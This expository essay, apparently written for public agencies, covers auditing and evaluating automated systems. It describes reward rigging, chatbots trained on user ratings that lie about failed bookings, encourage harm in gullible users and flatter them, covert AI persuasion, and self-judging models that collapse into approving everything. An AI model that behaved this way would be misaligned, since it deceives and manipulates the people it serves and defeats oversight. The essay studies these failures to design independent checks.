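Tax authorities have combined random and targeted selection for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits because a model or rule suggests that the taxpayer owes more. Through its National Research Program, it also audits a random sample, weighted towards certain kinds of return. In the early 2010s, the program covered about 14,000 individual returns a year, or roughly one in 10,000. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to build the scores that select other audits.

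A hypothetical example illustrates what a tax office would lose without the random audits. The office receives 100,000 returns and can audit 1,000. The model gives 2,000 returns a high score, and these understate the tax owed by \$5,000 on average. The other 98,000 understate it by \$200 on average.

| | All 1,000 audits on high scores | 900 on high scores, 100 random audits of the rest |
|---|---|---|
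| Tax recovered | \$5.0 million | \$4.52 million |
| What the office can estimate | High-score returns only | The whole tax gap, \$29.6 million on average |

The random audits cost \$480,000 in lost revenue, a little under 10%. In return, the office learns that two-thirds of the missing tax is in returns that its model rates as low-risk. This estimate is rough because each of the 100 random audits represents 980 returns. If underpayments among low-score returns have a standard deviation of \$1,000, the standard error is about \$9.8 million. Pooling five years of audits would reduce it to \$4.4 million.

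In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a 2022 paper based on a collaboration with the IRS, Henderson and colleagues tested methods on real audit data to see whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the tax gap. Their method sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment and audits higher bins with higher probability, but leaves every return some chance of selection. Weighting the results to account for that chance gives an unbiased estimate of the tax gap. The method recovered about as much money as methods that don't guarantee an unbiased estimate, which suggests that a tax authority can make random selection much cheaper by concentrating it on returns with high predicted underpayment.

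The random audits also helped explain a racial disparity. The IRS doesn't record race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

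The targeted audits were enough to show that audit rates differed, but not whether better targeting would have produced the same gap, because they included no data on people the IRS did not audit. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit among people who claimed the credit. Selecting the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Those rates tended to rise when the selection minimized the share of audits that find nothing, or when it focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax.

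The choice of success measure therefore produced much of the disparity. An official who judged audits by how often they found an error would have thought the programme was well run. The audit process can also add to the errors it counts. The IRS conducts most audits of this credit by post and normally disallows the credit if the claimant doesn't reply, so a claimant who didn't understand the letter can be recorded as having made an error.

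Random audits take up the time of auditors and of taxpayers whom nobody suspects. This is a serious objection, and a tax authority could respond by keeping the audits short or compensating people whose returns turn out to be correct. But only one return in 10,000 is audited at random, and without these audits the authority has no independent way to discover that its targeted audits keep selecting the wrong people.

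### Testing each update on a separate pool

An agency also needs independent outcomes to decide whether a new version of its system is better than the old one. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit pipeline that screens alerts about companies' owners, such as a match with a sanctions list or bad press. Analysts review every alert the system flags, so they see all of its false alarms, but they check only 5% of the alerts it clears, so they see about one in 20 of its misses.

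Partway through, the regulator narrows the rule, and the old system starts flagging too much. A search program proposes changes, such as raising an ownership threshold. If the pipeline accepts any change that reduces visible errors, loosening the screen counts as an improvement. Suppose a change removes 100 false alarms but adds 1,000 misses. Analysts find only 50 of those misses on average, so visible errors fall by 50.

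In the gated version, each change had to pass a test on past cases with complete labels. Suppose the change fixes $b$ cases of the kind that prompted it and breaks $c$, out of $n$ on which that kind of error is possible. The gate computes

$$\hat g = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

and requires the lower end of the 95% interval around $\hat g$ to be above zero. The change must also break no more than 0.5% of all the cases that the current system gets right. One candidate proposed to ignore official designations such as sanctions. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so it passed the first condition easily, but it broke 864 of 6,696 correct decisions and failed the second.

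| Over 90 simulated runs | With the separate test | Visible errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted changes that increased true error | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of true flags missed | 0 | 49 |

In one setting without the test, the system ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false alarm rate exactly matched the correct system's. A benefits office that reviews every suspected fraud but few approved claims has the same imbalance, and could miss fraud in the same way.

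Akhtyamov points out that the zero harmful changes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test cases and the cases used to audit the test came from the same stream. The data were synthetic, and neither the screening agent nor the program that proposed changes was a language model. The comparison between the two columns is still informative because both versions used the same proposal process and received the same alerts.

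The test pool has to match the current rules. When Akhtyamov kept the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Someone had to write down the new rule and use it to relabel the past cases. After the largest rule change, the 0.5% limit also blocked the correct repair in half the runs, because random errors in the simulation made the repair look too risky. A limit of 1% let it through every time.

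A real agency can't relabel its archive so easily, because no written rule can determine who would have repaid a loan or survived without treatment. It has to build the pool from cases whose outcomes it learned independently of the system, such as random audits, loans granted by lottery and holdout patients.

Even a good pool of cases becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes how errors in repeated approval tests can add up to a gradual decline in performance, which drug regulators call "bio-creep". If each update is allowed to break 0.5% of previously correct decisions, 20 updates could break nearly 10%, even if each one passed. An agency can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with the first approved version, and by adding new randomly selected cases to the pool every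 year.

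## Learning from approval that the system can influence

Random audits and holdouts work for facts such as unpaid tax or a patient's death, which someone can check without relying on the system. Approval, such as a satisfaction score, is harder to measure independently because a system's decisions can change what people know and want. Even a random survey then measures opinions the system helped to form.

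### A child who chooses which parent to ask

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn more reward. A reward function defines the program's goal by assigning a value to each outcome. Because a good reward function is hard to write, engineers often have the program learn one from people's feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a program learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. The program's actions can then affect the feedback, and it earns more reward if the feedback leads it to learn a goal that is easy to achieve.

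In their example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child earns a reward of 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother earns 10 and asking the father earns 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, having already chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask.

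A process for learning a goal is riggable if the learner's actions can shift, in expectation, which goal it ends up with, and unriggable if they can't. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. In the example, everything depends on what the parents would say:

- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.
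- If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of each goal whomever they ask. But it isn't uninfluenceable. When the parents disagree, the goal still depends on whom the child asked.

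In symbols, let $\pi$ be the learner's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let $h$ be a complete history of what it did and observed. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it leads to,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Write $R_B$ for the banking goal and $R_D$ for the medical one. When the parents' answers are independent, the average is $\tfrac12 R_B+\tfrac12 R_D$ for either parent. When the child knows that they disagree, it is $R_B$ for the mother and $R_D$ for the father. The process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about the state of the world, $\mu$:

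$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

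Worse, a riggable process can lead a system to choose an action that scores lower by every standard it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever the child's career. A child who knows what each parent would say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But asking the father would be better by either standard, giving a future banker 10 instead of 9 and a future doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a choice, while any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its goals.

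A public agency could improve its own score if it could choose which panel of residents to consult. Suppose a city's transport system takes its goal from one panel. Commuters would ask for faster main roads, which the system can easily improve by a large amount, while people in the outer districts would ask for evening buses, where large gains are harder to produce. Consulting the commuters guarantees the better score. The records would show a real consultation with sincere answers, and the city might even pay extra to hold it.

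### Putting the goal out of the system's reach

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the learner. They compare three instructions about a goal that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. A program told to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago can't affect it. A program told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write its own. A program told to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the program on gains nothing by rewriting what is in the envelope.

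To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy, such as "always ask the mother", and defines the goal as the one this policy would have produced. In a test on a small grid, money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The correct goal is whatever the mother would say.

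| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | True score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

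In the second row, the learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asks, its learning process treats both goals as equally likely, so the money counts for half of 10. An agency does much the same when it keeps postponing a survey because it expects bad results. The third row is a clear case of self-approval, since the learner's own measure is more than double its true score.

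Because the mother's answer is correct by definition in the test, the result shows that the remedy keeps a learner to the default goal, but not that the default goal is a good one. The remedy also requires someone to work out the goal rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a problem for public agencies, whose goals residents and courts must be able to change. A city can at least keep the system from choosing the panel by fixing the date, the questions and a lottery for members before deployment.

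### When decisions change what people want

Drawing the panel by lot doesn't help if the system changes the members' minds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's judgements should count when the person wants one thing before a decision and another after it. In their formal model, a person has a different reward function for each state of mind, and the system's actions can move the person between states. They compare eight objectives for such a system and find a fault in every one.

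To see how far the objectives diverge, suppose a city's system closes a street to cars for three years. Residents rate the first year −2, compared with 0 for leaving the street open. Living with the closure changes their minds, and they rate each later year +3.

| Whose preferences count | Score for the closure | Main fault of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' preferences at each moment | −2 + 3 + 3 = +4 | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
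| Their final preferences | 3 × 3 = +9 | Ignores earlier objections, so influence pays even more |
| Their initial preferences | 3 × (−2) = −6 | Gives no weight to good reasons for changing one's mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | −6, if nothing else changes their minds | Gives up on helping people to a better view than they would have reached alone |
| Preferences at each moment, with influence forbidden | Not allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
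| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | −2 | Misses later benefits and harms |
| Preferences that some authority considers correct | Depends on the authority | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
| Every version of a resident must prefer the result to inaction | Not allowed | Often permits only inaction |

Many people would side with the later residents, since they have experienced the closure. But Carroll and colleagues describe a much worse case with a similar pattern. A system shows conspiracy theories to Bob, who initially hates them and rates the first one −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. From the third one on, the ratings he gave at the time add up to more than if the system had left him alone. Ratings alone aren't enough to determine whether someone learned from experience or was manipulated. That also takes a judgement about how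 the change came about.

A system that sticks to people's initial preferences can push them into situations they don't want, even though this approach seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him dislike it. A system that acted on his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he was.

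No planning period avoids the problem. A system that looks only a short way ahead has less time to change people's minds and less to gain from doing so, but it also misses slow damage. Clickbait headlines, for example, attract clicks today but lose readers' trust later. Carroll and colleagues study longer periods in a simple class of cases where a change of preferences is permanent. They prove that if people give higher average ratings after the change than they ever could before it, any system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will bring the change about.

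They assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and can say what would have happened if the system had done nothing, neither of which is easy for a city. They suggest that the model could also describe the combined preferences of a group, but leave this to later work. In a group, average approval can also rise without anybody changing their mind, because opponents of a street closure may move away and supporters may move in.

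A city can measure several objectives without choosing one. It can survey the same residents before and after the decision, along with residents of similar streets where the system isn't in use. The comparison streets give an estimate of what people would have wanted without the system, which is the preference Armstrong and colleagues' remedy would protect. If approval rises only on the closed street, officials know that the closure changed minds. They can then ask whether residents had accurate information and whether anyone withheld the drawbacks.

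### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Most of the direct evidence on learning from approval comes from commercial or experimental chatbots, and none of the experiments described below took place in a public agency. They are still relevant because an agency that retrains a chatbot on residents' ratings would be using the same method.

In 2024, before any well-known failure of this kind in a deployed chatbot, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it on simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that is small by today's standards, and repeatedly trained it to produce more conversations that earned a thumbs-up. Other language models played the users in four settings:

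- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
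- In political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The model had gone through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Since real therapy users would not all reward bad advice, the researchers ran a version in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the chatbot also targeted them without that hint.

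Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The harm also doesn't show up in the average satisfaction score, which has gone up, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

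Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on bad feedback does, but not how often people give such feedback. The booking case needs the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't require gullible users. A benefits office could run into the same problem if its chatbot told a claimant that it had submitted a form when it hadn't. The claimant would rate the conversation highly and learn weeks later that the form was never submitted. The office could avoid this particular error by training on whether the form arrived.

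### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

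OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. The trial compared users' approval of two versions, but the new one had learned from users' approval, so OpenAI was testing the model with the same kind of measure that had distorted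 it.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if user trials look good. A public agency that judges its chatbot by resident satisfaction would need a similar rule. It should decide in advance which factual errors or staff complaints would stop a release, because a high satisfaction score makes them easy to dismiss.

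### When users prefer the less accurate assistant

A more recent experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far accuracy and approval can diverge. They tested the model GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions, which were no added instructions, instructions to be mildly agreeable, instructions to be strongly agreeable, and instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They then asked it factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer.

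| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The instructions had little effect on the model's knowledge but a large effect on whether it kept a correct answer.

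In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The agreeable versions scored no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite agreeable. In a second study, 198 people used the assistant for feedback on their emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

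An agency that chose between these versions by satisfaction alone would reject the most reliable one. This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, an agency could regain some approval by making its chatbot more tactful, without making it less accurate.

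### How preference training amplifies agreement

Developers commonly use people's preferences in two steps. They first ask raters to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot agree more often with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

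Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the strength of the training. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot's probabilities are

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. If a share $p$ of the original answers agrees with the false belief, that share changes by

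$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For weak training, this simply means that agreeing answers get the higher average score.

Suppose a resident wrongly believes that a deadline has passed, and the chatbot initially agrees in 30% of its answers. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correcting one and $\beta=2$, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. If it scores them 0.5 lower, the share falls to 14%. The result also depends on the initial share. If the chatbot initially agreed in only 1 of every 1,000 answers, the same training in favour of agreement would raise this to fewer than 3 in 1,000.

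The bias in the reward comes from the raters, but a count of their choices can mislead. In the standard model of such comparisons, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time for 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time for the other 10%, where agreement would be dangerous. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average.

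Shapira and colleagues then measured this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. They also had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest.

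Their proposed repair reduces the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to keep agreement from rising. In the deadline example, this penalty is 0.5. They didn't test the repair in full training, and it requires a way to tell whether a belief is false. An office can verify a deadline, but it can't verify a resident's opinion of a street closure in the same way.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they then reward answers that agree with their own mistakes. This conjecture is untested, but if it is right, residents' ratings of a city chatbot are a riskier source of training data than the judgements of independent raters who see the same conversations.

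### Whether preferences are to blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict ordinary text, then on example conversations, and then on preferences. The researchers used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

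Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Every model's score after learning from example conversations was at least 92% of its score after preference training. The example conversations outnumbered the preference data by between 7 and 43 to one, and the data sets that expressed sycophancy most strongly all consisted of example conversations.

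These results conflict less with the formal analysis than the title suggests. Shapira and colleagues prove that preference training amplifies agreement if the reward favours it, as they found it did for a minority of prompts. Yang and colleagues found an increase in a minority of comparisons. In all three models' preference data, they also found that the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, which is the kind of bias the formal analysis starts from.

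The disagreement is over how much of a finished chatbot's sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, and therefore who should fix it. Developers should change how they collect and use ratings if those preferences are the main source. If most of the sycophancy comes from example conversations, correcting the ratings alone won't be enough, and the developers who chose those conversations bear more of the responsibility.

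The available models can't settle this. Yang and colleagues point out that more advanced chatbots, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the example conversations. Raters' bias may therefore have entered through those earlier chatbots. A cleaner test would compare a model trained on example conversations written entirely by people with one trained on conversations written by a preference-trained chatbot. The study also doesn't test the effect of adding a chatbot's own users' ratings to its training, as OpenAI did with a popular chatbot in April 2025.

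Part of the dispute comes from using one word for two behaviours, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the question itself contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only learned to predict text leaned towards B, and they leaned further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. This behaviour therefore comes from the earliest stage of training.

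The tendency to give in to a user during a conversation appears later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the earliest versions of the models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version abandoned them more often, including those that had not yet had preference training. Preference training then reduced the problem in one model family and worsened it in another. When the user named a wrong alternative, the later versions switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

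On either view, an agency that buys a chatbot can't guarantee an honest assistant by leaving residents' ratings out of the training data, because the purchased model may already give in too easily to users. The agency should test the model before deployment and after every retraining by asking it questions with known answers and insisting on a wrong answer.

### How far a system can shift public opinion

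A system can raise approval by telling people what they already believe. It could also do so by persuading them, and recent experiments show that chatbots are good at this when the conversation is about the topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

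The most persuasive arguments aren't necessarily the most accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, in which arguments full of facts and evidence were the most persuasive. But the more information the chatbots gave, the less accurate they tended to be.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris supporters almost four points toward him, and one that argued for Harris moved Trump supporters about 2.3 points toward her. The effects were weaker a month later and were seldom large enough to change how people planned to vote.

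In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They built their own chatbot service and gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot that argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

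| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a \$1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The broader measure of attitudes shifted slightly, but the covert effect on support for the payment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

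Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never saw its arguments, its average effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade much less than a discussion of the subject itself.

The researchers measured the 21-point effect straight after the conversation, and some of it would probably fade. In an earlier part of the same study, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect on their attitudes remained three weeks later. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, so neither result necessarily applies to issues on which people have made up their minds.

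This is fairly reassuring about a general-purpose chatbot that slips politics into requests for recipes and travel plans, but less so about a public agency's own chatbot. A housing office's assistant discusses the housing office in nearly every conversation, so it could defend the office's decisions without changing the subject. No experiment has measured how much such an assistant could raise approval of the agency that runs it.

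A housing office could measure how its chatbot affects approval by having staff answer some enquiries instead, then later asking both groups of applicants the same questions about its decisions. It should also check what happened to their applications. If the chatbot's users approve more of the office but were housed no sooner and know less about their right to appeal, their higher approval is not evidence of a better service.

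## Systems that judge their own outputs

Developers can train a chatbot without residents' ratings by having a language model score its own answers and learn from the scores. Researchers call this self-rewarding training. It's cheap, which makes it tempting where human ratings are slow or expensive to collect.

The judge is the model or person whose score serves as the training reward. If the model in training is also the judge, the score can rise because the answers have improved or because the model now gives higher scores to answers of the same quality.

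### Two ways to raise the same score

Suppose a benefits office uses one model both to draft letters and to check them. Of 100 letters, 60 are correct and 40 contain a mistake. The model approves all the correct letters and half of the faulty ones, so 80 pass. If $a$ is the share of correct letters and $f$ the share of faulty letters that the model approves, the pass rate is

$$R = a + (1-a)f$$

If the model writes 10 more correct letters, 85 pass. If it writes no better but approves 60% of the faulty letters instead of 50%, 84 pass. The reward is almost the same in both cases, but only the extra correct letters help claimants.

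Leniency also reduces the reward for improving. Once the model approves 80% of faulty letters, the pass rate is 92%. Writing 10 more correct letters raises it to 94%, while approving another 10% of the faulty ones raises it to 96%. If the model approves everything, writing correct letters doesn't raise the pass rate.

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes answer $y$, and $r_\theta(y)$ the score it gives that answer. By the product rule, a small change in the parameters affects the average score in two ways:

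$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{write different answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{score the same answers differently}}$$

A system trained to maximise the average score it gives its own answers can raise that score by giving better answers or by scoring more leniently. Training follows the sum of these two effects, so it doesn't favour better answers over more lenient scoring. If the judge is frozen, meaning that training doesn't update it, the scoring effect is zero.

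### Collapse into constant approval

In *Soft-SVeRL*, a study from the AI company Cohere, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without any safeguard. They trained a small model to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model in training answered those questions about its own output, and its reward depended on the share of items it passed.

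Dash and colleagues measured real performance with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a simple program can check. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while its own measure of success improved. They attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the model outputs "yes" for almost every item, whether or not the answer meets it.

Shared parameters are only part of their explanation. The model also tends to be overconfident about the kind of answer it writes most readily, so it misses the same errors when judging answers as when writing them. A judge can therefore do well on a standard set of test answers but badly on the answers it scores during training.

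They tried several repairs together:

- They gave the model labelled examples, which are answers with a known verdict on each checklist item, and trained it to judge these correctly.
- They had it judge each item several times and reused its clearest verdicts on its own recent answers as further examples. This is called replay.
- They added a penalty for saying yes when an answer had failed the checklist overall but some of the repeated judgements had still approved an item.

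| Version of self-judging, after 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples and a strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples and a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| With replay added | 76.3% |
| With replay and eight judgements per item instead of three | 77.0% |

The repairs turned a loss into a gain of about three points. But these runs lasted 100 steps and the collapse took 400, so they don't show that the repaired version stays stable. The labelled examples also have to come from outside the model, which gives up part of the saving that made self-judging attractive. Replay can't replace them, because its labels are the model's own judgments.

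Larger outside models were much better judges. When one of them scored the checklists, the trained model reached 84% to 85% after 500 steps. With rule-based checks, which make no mistakes on this benchmark, it reached 88.9%. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the initial model as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Freezing the judge avoided the collapse, but this judge's scores weren't good enough to improve the model.

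### What changes when the judge learns too

How accurate does a self-judging model have to be at the start? Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this by comparing a model's scores with those of an outside judge. For an answer $y$ to question $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the model's own score and $o(x,y)$ the outside score, both between 0 and 1. Their agreement is

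$$\text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

If every score is either 0 or 1, this average is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. It covers answers that the current model writes, so it can change after every round of training even if the judge stays the same.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered questions that tested the safety of its responses. In each round, it wrote five answers per question, judged them and trained on its own preferences. GPT-5 served as the outside judge. At the start, 89.9% of the answers were good and the two judges agreed on 84.8% of them. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, 92.2% of the answers were good.

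Zhu and colleagues then lowered the initial agreement by reversing some of the model's correct verdicts. Over three rounds, answer quality rose by only 0.3 points at 80.6% agreement, and it fell by 6.1 points at 76.3% and by 13.3 points at 72.1%.

Wrong verdicts would do some damage even if the judge never changed, so the researchers ran a frozen-judge control to separate that damage from the effect of a changing judge. Both versions of the experiment started with the same model and the same faulty verdicts, so their first update was the same. After that, one version used the current model as its judge and the other kept the initial model. The writer kept learning in both, and nobody reversed any more verdicts.

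| Initial agreement | Change in quality in round 1, both versions | Further change by round 3, judge also learns | Further change by round 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 points | −1.6 points | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 points | −7.2 points | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 points | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 17.0% | −29.5 points | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

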